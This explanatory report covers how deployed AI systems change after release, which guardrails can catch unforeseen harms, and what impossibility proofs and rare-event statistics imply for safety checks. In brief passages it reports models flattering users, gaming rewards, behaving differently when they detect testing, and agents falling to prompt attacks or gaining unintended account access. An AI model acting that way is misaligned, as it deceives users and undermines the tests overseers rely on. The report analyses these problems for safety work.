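# Unforeseen Harms from AI Systems That Keep Changing, and What Guardrails Can Catch

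## How AI systems keep changing after release, and what guardrails do

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants keep changing after release. Developers train new versions and add tools, some systems store notes from earlier tasks for later use, and users find new uses for the software. An update, which is a change the developer makes to a released system, can improve most answers and still cause harm that no one had tested for. Developers rely on guardrails, which are any measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system, including training rules, filters, monitoring and shutdown. Many guardrails depend on someone having described the harm beforehand, which is hard when the system will be different in six months.

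A single change can reach many people. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). By early December, more than 100 million of them were paying, Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google's models were also processing nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute through its developer interfaces, more than four times the rate a year earlier. A harm that affects one in a million ChatGPT users each week would reach about 1,200 people weekly.

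Developers also update their systems often. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list new or revised text and voice models on seven dates between September 3 and October 26, 2026, along with dozens of changes to tools and settings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the year after launch. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.) The developer of one coding assistant has retrained its model as often as every five hours.

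### How developers train a model

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. Its answers depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to make the real one more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

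The developer then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. For ChatGPT, OpenAI uses a broad set of ideal responses that people or existing models have written.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model produces responses, and a scoring procedure rates them with reward signals, which are scores used in training to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts relative to the others shapes the model's final behaviour, and OpenAI calls the choice of signals a difficult question. Sometimes a model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Because the same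 weights produce every answer, training aimed at the model's tone can also change its advice about medicines.

### The parts around the model

The model is only one part of a product like ChatGPT. The developer also starts each conversation with a system prompt, standing instructions that users normally do not see. Rewriting the prompt does not require retraining the model and takes effect at once. In January 2026, OpenAI made one of its models more conversational by changing the system prompt (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

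An agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and runs in a loop. The model selects an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model selects the next action. An agent's memory is text from earlier tasks that the software stores and later puts back into the input, so memory can change what the agent does without changing its weights. A self-evolving agent changes its own weights, memory, tools or workflow based on past tasks.

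Agents are now consumer products. More than 35 million people a week use ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's agents for office tasks and programming, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers, even between conversations. Since late October, dots can also text their owners unprompted.

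### What changes, and who decides

Four things can change once an AI system is in use: the model's weights, the parts around the model, the users and their habits, and the world the system works in. The developer controls the weights, shares control of the surrounding parts with users, and can at most influence users and the outside world.

A new model can reach people who never chose it, sometimes through another company's product. The technology site 9to5Mac reports that after OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, Apple's next operating systems sent the requests that Siri passes to ChatGPT to GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o.

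Developers and users share control over the surrounding parts. The developer writes the system prompt and builds the tools, while users decide which accounts to connect and fill the memory through their conversations. These parts can also change by mistake. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that one of its models spent reasoning at two settings, because users preferred faster answers, and unintentionally shortened it at a third setting meant for harder questions. The company restored that setting on February 4. Until then, users with hard questions got a different product, even though the model's weights may not have changed.

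Users' habits can shift a lot within a year. By May 2025 people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Users' habits can also change the product. In September 2026 OpenAI changed the default permissions for new connections to health records, so that ChatGPT can use the records when relevant without asking each time, unless users change their settings. It did this because more than 70 percent of the feature's users had already chosen this option. Earlier users' choices thus became the default for later users, some of whom may never look at the setting. This is a small feedback loop, in which a system's outputs alter the data or people that later shape the system.

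Prices, laws and websites also change, whether or not the developer does anything. These changes affect agents more than chatbots, because other people's actions can trigger an agent. For example, a subscriber can have ChatGPT start a task whenever a new email arrives, and the sender decides what the email contains. Engineers call a gradual change in a system's behaviour or in its operating conditions "drift", and it can cause problems even when the system hasn't been updated.

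### Known harms, known frequencies and surprises

Traffic lights illustrate how much people can know about a harm in advance. City engineers knew roughly how often the old bulbs burned out, so they could replace them on a schedule. This was a known harm of known frequency. When cities began to install LED lamps, engineers knew that a new unit might fail early, but they did not yet have the years of records that would show how often. This was a known harm of unknown frequency. The engineers who chose LEDs to save electricity generally did not foresee another harm. LEDs give off much less heat than the old bulbs, so in winter storms snow stuck to some of the lamps and drivers could not read the signal.

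Each of these cases also occurs in AI. A developer can ask a model several thousand factual questions, measure how often it gets that kind of question wrong, and decide whether the rate is acceptable. It is easy to imagine an agent buying the wrong item, but OpenAI only began letting dots make purchases in November 2026, and a few weeks of use by a limited group of subscribers cannot show how often this would happen among all users. Harms that nobody has thought of can only be listed after they occur.

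From here on, an unforeseen harm means one for which nobody had written a test or rule before it occurred, even if staff had worried about it. For example, OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before its April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, but it had no launch test for it. Without a test, a worry can still stop a release if someone in charge acts on it, but there is no score that anyone has to justify ignoring.

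Harms also move between categories. Once engineers knew about the snow, they could test for it. Harms can move the other way too, though this gets less attention. An error rate applies only to the version and questions the developer tested, so after an update, or after users start asking a new kind of question, a known frequency may become unknown again.

### Guardrails, from training to shutdown

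**Training rules.** The earliest guardrail is a written description of how the model should behave, which the developer uses in training. OpenAI revised its version, the Model Spec, four times between September 2025 and August 2026. The October 2025 revision extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania, and added a section against encouraging users' isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Developers can write rules this specific only for problems they know about, but broader rules require less foresight. Under the September 2025 revision, agents should stay within an agreed scope and prefer reversible actions, which could help in situations nobody foresaw. However, the model must then apply the rule correctly in a case that nobody has checked.

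**Pre-release evaluation.** Before releasing a new version, the developer tests it. In the procedure OpenAI described in 2025, some tests measured mathematics, coding and chat, and others measured safety. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, including, for the most advanced models, help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI used tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) more to track progress than to block a release, but after the GPT-4o update it promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking one. For each test, the developer needs to choose the questions, scoring method and failure threshold before seeing the results.

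Even a good set of test questions differs from real use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings, without the many kinds of interaction that occur in practice. The same input can also produce different outputs, because software usually picks each token partly at random from the probable ones, so one good answer does not guarantee the next. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently in real use.

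**Expert testing.** People who know the product well also talk with the new version for a while and judge how it responds. OpenAI's staff call these sessions "vibe checks". In red teaming, a more hostile variant, testers inside or outside the company try to make the system misbehave. Testers can notice that something is odd without a list of harms to look for, so expert testing is one of the few checks before release with a fair chance of catching unforeseen harms. But a few people testing for a short time see only a small part of what a billion users will do, and what they report is often an impression, which a manager can easily set aside when the measurements look good.

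**A/B test.** The developer next gives the new version to a small group of users while others keep the old one, and compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Because the users and their questions are real, the developer does not have to predict their behaviour, but it still has to choose what to measure. If people enjoy an answer that is bad for them, the ratings go up. Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people, and a short test cannot reveal an effect that takes months to build up.

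**Staged rollout.** Developers can then release a system to the public in steps, so that an undetected fault reaches fewer people at first. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model to a limited set of organisations on September 3, 2026, with wider access planned over the following days. Dots went first to adults on certain expensive plans, and individual subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Staging can limit exposure to a harm that the developer cannot yet describe, provided there is enough time between steps for the harm to appear and for someone to recognise it. When GPT-6 came to ordinary chats in October, paying users got it one day before the rollout to everyone else began. A day is enough time to find a crash, but far too little to detect a change in people's habits.

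**Input and output filters.** While the system is running, separate software can check a user's message before the model answers it, or check the answer before the user sees it. The software can then block the text, remove part of it or send the conversation to another model. In 2025 OpenAI used this kind of routing for conversations that showed signs of acute distress. Filters are fast and can check every message, but the developer must supply the categories or patterns they look for. For example, when users share a Codex conversation, software removes secrets such as passwords if they match known patterns. OpenAI advises users to review the text themselves because other sensitive content may remain.

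With agents, checking actions can matter more than checking words. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a partly Filipino edition of its release notes, explains that before a dot pays for anything, the user has to review the merchant, items, total and card, then authorise the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The user may catch a mistake that no engineer imagined, but the engineers still had to decide beforehand that payments would need approval.

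**Post-release monitoring** means collecting and checking evidence about a system while it is in use. Rao and colleagues sort it into six kinds. Five check whether the system still works as intended, stays available, is understandable and of good quality for the people using it, withstands attack and misuse, and complies with regulations. The sixth checks its effects on people at large. Their review of 87 papers and three expert workshops found that tested methods, and even a common vocabulary, were still at an early stage.

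Monitoring can catch harms that nobody predicted, but only if it tracks something those harms affect and has an earlier level for comparison. In June 2025 OpenAI released a new version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, that was meant to improve the length of its responses. Automated monitoring then detected a rise in content flags, the marks that software puts on possibly objectionable material, and the company withdrew the version within a week. OpenAI did not need to predict this side effect because it was already counting flags for other reasons. The same system would have missed a side effect that nobody was measuring, such as worse advice about money.

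**Rollback.** The o4-mini case ended in a rollback, in which the developer replaces a released version with an earlier one. The developer needs a working copy of the old version and some reason to blame the new one, but doesn't need to understand the fault. A rollback restores weights, prompts and tools, but it does not recall an email that an agent has sent or undo a decision that a user made on bad advice. Notes that an agent saved under the faulty version may also stay in its memory unless someone removes them. By the time a slow harm becomes visible, returning to the older version may no longer be sensible, because users may have built their work around newer features and the developer may have retired the previous model.

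**Pause.** Finally, the developer can stop one conversation, a feature, a training run or the whole service. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that can pause or stop a conversation when an agent may have misread its instructions, so that the user can decide how to proceed. A pause requires less knowledge of the harm than any other guardrail, since a vague suspicion is enough. But someone must have the authority to act on that suspicion, and the means of stopping the system has to work. Stopping can also do damage, for example if an agent has cancelled a hotel room but not yet reserved the new one.

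## What can be proved about predicting software and writing complete safety rules

Testers can miss a harm because they run out of time or look in the wrong place. But mathematicians have also proved that some questions about software can't be answered by any general method, even with unlimited time and access to all the code. Several recent papers apply these proofs to AI guardrails, though some of the papers draw conclusions they don't prove.

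### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Running a program until it finishes confirms that it does, but a program still running after an hour might stop a minute later or never. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the program will stop on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

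Suppose someone claims to have written a program, D, that can always tell whether a program will stop on a given input. A programmer can then write a short program, G, that takes the code of any program and uses D to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If D predicts that it would stop, G goes into an endless loop. Otherwise, G stops. When G is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts, so D's prediction is wrong.

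The proof shows that every procedure for predicting whether programs stop fails on some program. A different procedure may get that program right, so the proof does not identify a program that nobody can ever understand. If a program stops, running it and waiting will eventually confirm this. No method can confirm every case in which a program runs forever. If one could, people could run it alongside the program, and whichever finished first would settle the question for any program, which the proof rules out.

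### Programs that nobody can certify

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies an AI agent that writes small programs and a software gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each one may run. The simplest rule in the paper is that a program must never "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden operation.

A program might run some other program until it stops, and then open a safe that should stay shut. The first program is harmless only if the other one never stops. A gatekeeper that certified every harmless program and no harmful one could therefore confirm that a program runs forever whenever it does. No procedure can do that for every program, so this gatekeeper cannot exist. Computer scientists call this argument a reduction because it turns one problem (halting) into another (safety), so that a solution to the second would also solve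 the first.

The puzzle can be Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. It had not been proved or disproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it finds an even number that is not such a sum. The program is harmless only if the conjecture is true, so a reviewer can understand every line and still not know whether it is harmless.

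Running the Goldbach program for a while does not help much. Pérez-Acle tested it for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut. Mathematicians have found no exception to Goldbach's conjecture below 4 × 10¹⁸. The same test did catch, at step 1,001, a similar program built on the false claim that every square is below one million. A gatekeeper can refuse to run the Goldbach program and would lose little. The proof only rules out a gatekeeper that admits every safe program and refuses every unsafe one.

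### Which rules evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle mainly asks what a gatekeeper can do if it must have evidence for every decision. He imagines two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Each entry needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a program that opens the safe, the certificate can be the number of steps it takes to do so, since anyone can run the program for that many steps and see whether the safe opens.

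The answer depends on the rule. Pérez-Acle examines the ban on opening the safe, a confidentiality rule and a rule about responding to requests.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
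| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but some programs take about T steps to check |

With a ban, watching the program catches every violation sooner or later, but a clean record so far never clears every safe program.

Confidentiality is harder because a program can leak a secret by producing no output. For example, a program might publish a 0 immediately if the secret is A, but if the secret is B, publish it only after finding the solution to a puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the program publishes nothing when the secret is B, and this difference reveals the secret. But an observer who sees no output cannot tell whether the program will never publish anything or is just slow. Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as when the program publishes the secret itself, but no method can confirm every leak.

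Observing a system for a limited time also cannot prove or disprove that it will eventually answer every request. A thousand quick answers do not guarantee the next one, and a customer who has waited a long time may still get a reply.

Pérez-Acle also proves that evidence can confirm a program follows a rule about visible behaviour only when a finite record settles the matter and nothing the program does later can change it. A log can confirm, for example, that a program published a signed statement before acting. Many of the rules people most want for AI agents are about what an agent must never do, such as misuse a password, and no log can confirm that a program will always comply.

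Even a longer rulebook leaves out some safe programs. For any reliable rulebook whose checking program is n bits long, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about n bits that the rulebook omits. The program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook contained such a certificate, it would have certified an unsafe program. A reliable rulebook therefore contains none, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. Someone could add this program to the rulebook by hand, but the new rulebook would omit another safe program.

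"About n bits" leaves out a fixed extra length. When Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra length was between 938 and 949 characters. The program that the rulebook omits here searches forever and does nothing useful. Every reliable rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs, but the proof does not establish that people would want to run any of them.

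### Time limits and approved lists

Real systems have time limits. If a program may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and see whether it opens the safe. Many programs can be checked faster, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend close to the full time limit on some programs, even very short ones.

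A quick check before running a program has to make mistakes or leave some cases undecided, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker returns "safe" with time to spare, the program takes the forbidden action, such as opening a locked safe. If it returns "unsafe", the program does nothing. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that used the whole limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

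Every physical computer also has finite memory, which in principle makes all these questions answerable. But a machine with only 100 bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰ different states, or about 10³⁰, and a checker would need about that many steps for the worst programs. That would take too long to be practical, and a laptop has far more than 100 bits.

A gatekeeper can still give a useful guarantee if it does not have to classify every program as safe or unsafe. It needs a list it can check that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Safe programs that nobody needs can be left off the list. The Linux operating system has a component of this kind for small programs that extend its core. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

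How many safe programs such a list rejects depends on how crude it is. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine of a simple type with three, four or five states, and compared the results with a list that admits only machines with no forbidden operation. The list never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9 percent of the safe three-state machines and 47.3 percent of the safe five-state ones. For confidentiality, the share admitted by a similar list, which forbids all publishing, fell from 35.3 to 10.9 percent. These machines are small enough to classify perfectly, so the lists reject safe machines because the lists are simple, not because of the halting problem. The results illustrate how a rule that is easy to check can become more restrictive as systems grow.

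### Does some prompt always get through?

Chatbots receive ordinary language, so their guardrails must judge requests as well as programs. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. He makes the argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, by adapting Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that if a consistent set of rules covers enough arithmetic and a machine can list the rules, some true statements about arithmetic cannot be proved from them.

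The proofs are in a preprint, Vassilev (2025), which starts with a policy that blocks certain prompts and a checker that accepts a statement about those prompts only if it has a valid proof. Under Theorem 2, there is always some true statement that has no proof the checker can accept. The paper concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

The unprovable statement in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a blocked prompt. In other words, x cannot be compressed into a program of length n or less. A short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints a million random digits usually can't be much shorter than the digits themselves. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

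A program could search through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of this statement for some prompt, and then output that prompt. The program must contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits (20 bits for a million), plus a fixed amount of other code. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits. If it found a proof, it would output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program that short can output. So a reliable checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is often true. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin published this form of Gödel's theorem in 1974.

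This does not show that a harmful prompt gets through. The proof takes x from the prompts that the policy already blocks, and the checker cannot determine the length of the shortest program that prints x. A filter can block x without computing that length, just as a spam filter can block an email without measuring how well it would compress.

Theorem 2 is not enough to establish Vassilev's conclusion, because it applies even to a filter that blocks every prompt. Such a filter blocks infinitely many prompts, so there are true statements about their compressibility that no checker can prove, yet no prompt gets through. Adding a requirement that the system be useful is still not enough. A museum could offer a chatbot that accepts only 200 approved questions and returns an approved answer to each, and visitors might find it helpful. To reach Vassilev's conclusion, one would have to show that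 a system open to a wide range of requests cannot separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones, which the proof does not do.

Theorem 3 extends the claim to real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, but this version has further problems. In one of its two cases, the statement about x is false, so the checker's failure to prove it is not a limitation. The other case relies on n growing large. But for each allowed prompt, a program slightly longer than the maximum prompt length can print it, so the statement is never true once n exceeds that program length.

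The halting problem does support the weaker conclusion that when users can ask an agent to run programs, no filter can admit every harmless request and block every harmful one. Whether a program is harmless may depend on an unsolved problem like Goldbach's conjecture. The developer can still choose which errors to accept. A strict filter, for example, can keep out harmful programs by also refusing some harmless ones.

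In June 2026, NIST presented the proof as showing that every fixed set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt, and concluded that developers should monitor and update guardrails continuously rather than install them once. Vassilev recommends that red teams keep looking for prompts that get past the guardrails, that developers update the guardrails against each prompt the red teams find, and that organisations limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

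This is good advice, but experience supports it better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition from 2025 in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Those results justify continued searching even if a perfect guardrail is mathematically possible. For unforeseen harms, limiting damage is the most useful part of the advice, because developers can't update a filter to block a prompt until someone has found that prompt.

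### Systems that change themselves

A developer might accept that no method works for all programs and check only its own system, but the result may not hold after the system changes itself. In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether it will.

In the paper, Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its successor has the same safety status, meaning both are safe or both are unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 extension of the halting problem. By that theorem, if a yes-or-no question about what programs compute has different answers for different programs,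 no algorithm can answer it correctly for all of them.

Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether a system's successor will be safe, even when the current system is known to be safe. The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input. The modification keeps the output for input 0 and makes the program run forever on all other inputs, so every safe program becomes unsafe. If the current program is known to be safe, it is therefore always correct to answer that its successor will be unsafe. The hard part is finding out whether the current program is safe.

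The conclusion still holds, as a different example shows. Take a family of programs that each print a number and stop. They all count as safe because they never open the safe. Suppose a modification turns the program that prints 17 into one that searches for a solution to puzzle number 17 and opens the safe if it finds one, and does the same for every other number. The current version is always safe, but its successor is safe only if the puzzle has no solution, and no algorithm can decide that for all puzzles. So no general method can determine whether a modification will keep a system safe, even if the system is safe today. The example depends on an update rule designed to create this problem, and Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that self-modifying systems are not necessarily unsafe.

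An automatic test often decides whether to accept a change to an AI system. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such test can always finish, accept every improvement and reject everything else. The counterexample is an update that is good if the test rejects it and bad if the test accepts it. Adding random choices to the test does not help, and hiding the test from the system only makes such an update harder to find. The theorem does not cover tests that consult a person, although people make mistakes too.

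Moser and colleagues also prove that the guarantee holds again if the test has a time limit and evaluates a limited number of proposals, but it then covers only what the test can measure within the time limit. Suppose a system can solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly to meet the deadline, so its score is 0. The first update makes it fast on one task and causes it to fail another. Its score rises to 1, while the number of tasks it can solve falls to nine. After five such updates, the test has correctly measured an increase each time and the score is 5, but the system can solve only five tasks.

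This example needs no adversary and no program that refers to itself, so it is more relevant to ordinary updates than the puzzle programs are. It does not show how often real updates behave this way. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short test for routine use and occasionally repeating it with a much longer time limit. This would take little extra work and would reveal the lost abilities.

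### Building from proven parts

The same theorems do not rule out provably safe systems, because they concern arbitrary programs and engineers can choose which programs to build. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a finite set of models and operations already proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. This produces an infinite family of systems with the same guarantee. A revised version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), appeared in *Scientific Reports*.

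The proposal also requires the system to stop after a limited number of steps. Many neural networks already do this for a single output, because they perform a fixed number of additions and multiplications. Once a model is certain to finish, a separate program that Melo and colleagues call the judge can examine its output. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless standard answer instead, so the user receives only answers that the judge approves.

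The guarantee holds but depends on the judge, and Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining one that captures human values. If nobody thought to make the judge reject flattery, flattering answers will pass. The paper also points out that agents can break the guarantee, because a judge that approves each output separately has not assessed the whole sequence of actions. Limiting the total number of steps ensures that the agent stops, which makes its safety decidable but does not make the agent safe.

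Gumbau Mezquita objects that even a single finite system can take too long to check, and that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all finite systems at once. The checking time is a serious problem. The second limit matters less, because a developer who checks each version before running it never needs a certificate for every possible successor. But the developer does have to wait for each check to finish, and a check that takes a day cannot keep up with a coding assistant that gets new weights every five hours.

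Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compares gates that require a proof that a change is safe with gates that estimate whether it is. The proof can be simple. If a change of size d to the weights can shift the system's behaviour by at most L × d, and the present behaviour is at a distance m from anything unsafe, then every change smaller than m/L is safe. An estimating gate will sometimes accept an unsafe change if safe and unsafe changes look partly alike, and these errors accumulate over a long series of updates. To keep the expected number of errors to one in a million updates, such a gate must be extremely strict. In one example Scrivens calculates, it could accept at most about 87 useful changes, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that uses proofs.

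The practical evidence is much more limited. Scrivens tried the proof method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the gate accepted about 35 percent of the safe changes. Its guarantee against unsafe changes depended on an estimate of L. Without one, the guarantee held only for changes to at most 17,408 adjustable numbers, and GPT-2 has 124 million. The method also requires someone to define "unsafe" precisely enough to measure a distance from it.

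### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, so they apply equally to a checker that fails on one program in a trillion and one that fails on half. Pérez-Acle therefore ran 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, to see how often a simple test with a time limit would fail.

Only 1.6 percent of the programs were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost immediately. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2 percent of those with 24. For the longest programs, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9 percent and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2 percent. Across all lengths, a test of 64 steps missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. No fixed time limit can catch every unsafe program, since a program can always open the safe after the test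 ends, but random programs rarely take that long.

Even with 4,096 steps, the confidentiality test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of the compliant programs, depending on their length. At the two longest limits that Pérez-Acle analysed in detail, all the wrongly rejected programs published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so at any cutoff one output was longer than the other. Longer testing would not have corrected this error, though a better way of comparing the outputs might have.

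Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones, and warns that the rates apply only to random programs. Code from an AI agent is not random. If developers train an agent partly on whether its programs pass a check, training favours whatever passes, even if no one intends it to favour programs that are unsafe in ways the check misses. The agent's programs could then fail much more often than random ones. Estimating how often requires samples of the agent's actual work, which can miss rare harms.

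All of these proofs also require an exact, written rule. No such rule exists for an unforeseen harm, so even a complete proof that a system obeys its existing rules would not cover it. For example, a proof that a traffic signal never shows green in two conflicting directions would not have ruled out snow covering its LED lamps.

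## Mathematical models of rare harms, combined changes and feedback

Prediction can fail even without an attacker or an undecidable question. Some harms are too rare to appear in testing, and others occur only when two changes that testers tried separately are combined. A system can also influence the people whose behaviour supplies its next training data. Fairly simple formulas describe all of these problems, but they need numbers that developers often don't have.

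### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose each conversation has the same small chance p of causing a particular harm, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations all pass without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, so statisticians look for the value of p at which it is only 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

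If n trials produce no harm, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from endoscopic operations. After 300 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 1 in 100.

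A developer that finds no harm in 100,000 test conversations can put the upper bound on the rate of harm at 3 in 100,000. If the public has a billion conversations a week, up to 30,000 of them could still be harmful. Lowering that figure to 30 would take 100 million test conversations with no harm found, and lowering it to one would take 3 billion, as many as the public has in three weeks.

The 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. It recommends starting from a prior, which gives the probability of each possible rate before the test, based on existing knowledge. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 100,000 clean conversations, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected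 10,000 harms a week, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 5,000.

All these figures assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose long conversations with distressed users make up 1 in 1,000 test conversations but 1 in 100 real ones. The test then included only 100 of them, so up to 3 percent of such conversations could be harmful. The public has 10 million of them a week, so up to 300,000 could be harmful, ten times the original figure. If the test included none, it cannot rule out that all 10 million are harmful.

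Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. A developer might reach 100,000 conversations by running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each. If the harm depends almost entirely on the scenario, the test amounts to 1,000 trials, and the upper bound rises to 3 million harmful conversations a week.

Finally, the upper bound depends on how many harmful answers the scoring catches. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the harm is unforeseen, the scoring may catch none, and 100,000 apparently clean conversations would then set no upper bound. The transcripts may still be useful, because staff can search them once they know what to look for.

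Counting failures also ignores how likely each query was to produce one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast specified behaviours across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

### Changes that are safe separately

Suppose a developer can turn each of ten changes to a system on or off, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Testing the original and each change by itself covers 11 of them. The other 1,013 combine two or more changes, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. For k changes, the number of untested combinations is 2ᵏ − k − 1, which exceeds a million when k is 20.

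A developer that releases all ten changes together can test just that version. The other combinations matter when users choose their own settings, when several A/B tests overlap, or when the full version fails and the developer wants to know which changes to keep. They also matter for agents that keep changing themselves.

Testing changes one at a time is enough if their effects are additive. For example, if change A causes one extra error per 10,000 answers and change B causes two, additive effects would mean three extra errors with both changes. More generally, the combined effect is a + b + c, where a and b are the separate effects and c is the interaction between them. Testing each change separately measures a and b but not c.

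A test that records only pass or fail can miss the risk of combining changes, even when their effects simply add up. Suppose a model counts as too flattering if it scores above 10, and it now scores 4. Change A adds 4 points and so does change B. With either change alone, the model scores 8 and passes, but with both it scores 12 and fails. A developer that kept the scores could have predicted this. OpenAI suspected a combined effect of this general kind after its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, whose changes had each looked beneficial alone.

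Companies that run many A/B tests at once have reason to check for interactions between them, though these are less common than people might think, according to Microsoft's *A/B Interactions*. Spotify, where more than 300 teams run over 10,000 experiments a year, reports that detectable interactions are rare when experiments change different parts of the product. They are more likely when two experiments change the same feature, such as the ranking of the home feed.

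Two changes to a language model's weights are more like two experiments on the same feature, because the same weights produce every answer. The websites' experience is therefore only weak evidence that the effects of retraining add up, though it is better evidence for changes such as a new payment screen and a new voice.

With agents, the danger often comes from combining two things that are harmless separately. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose rules let an authorised group use the bank accounts stored in the agent's memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores a new account in memory. Only the two updates together give Bob access to that account.

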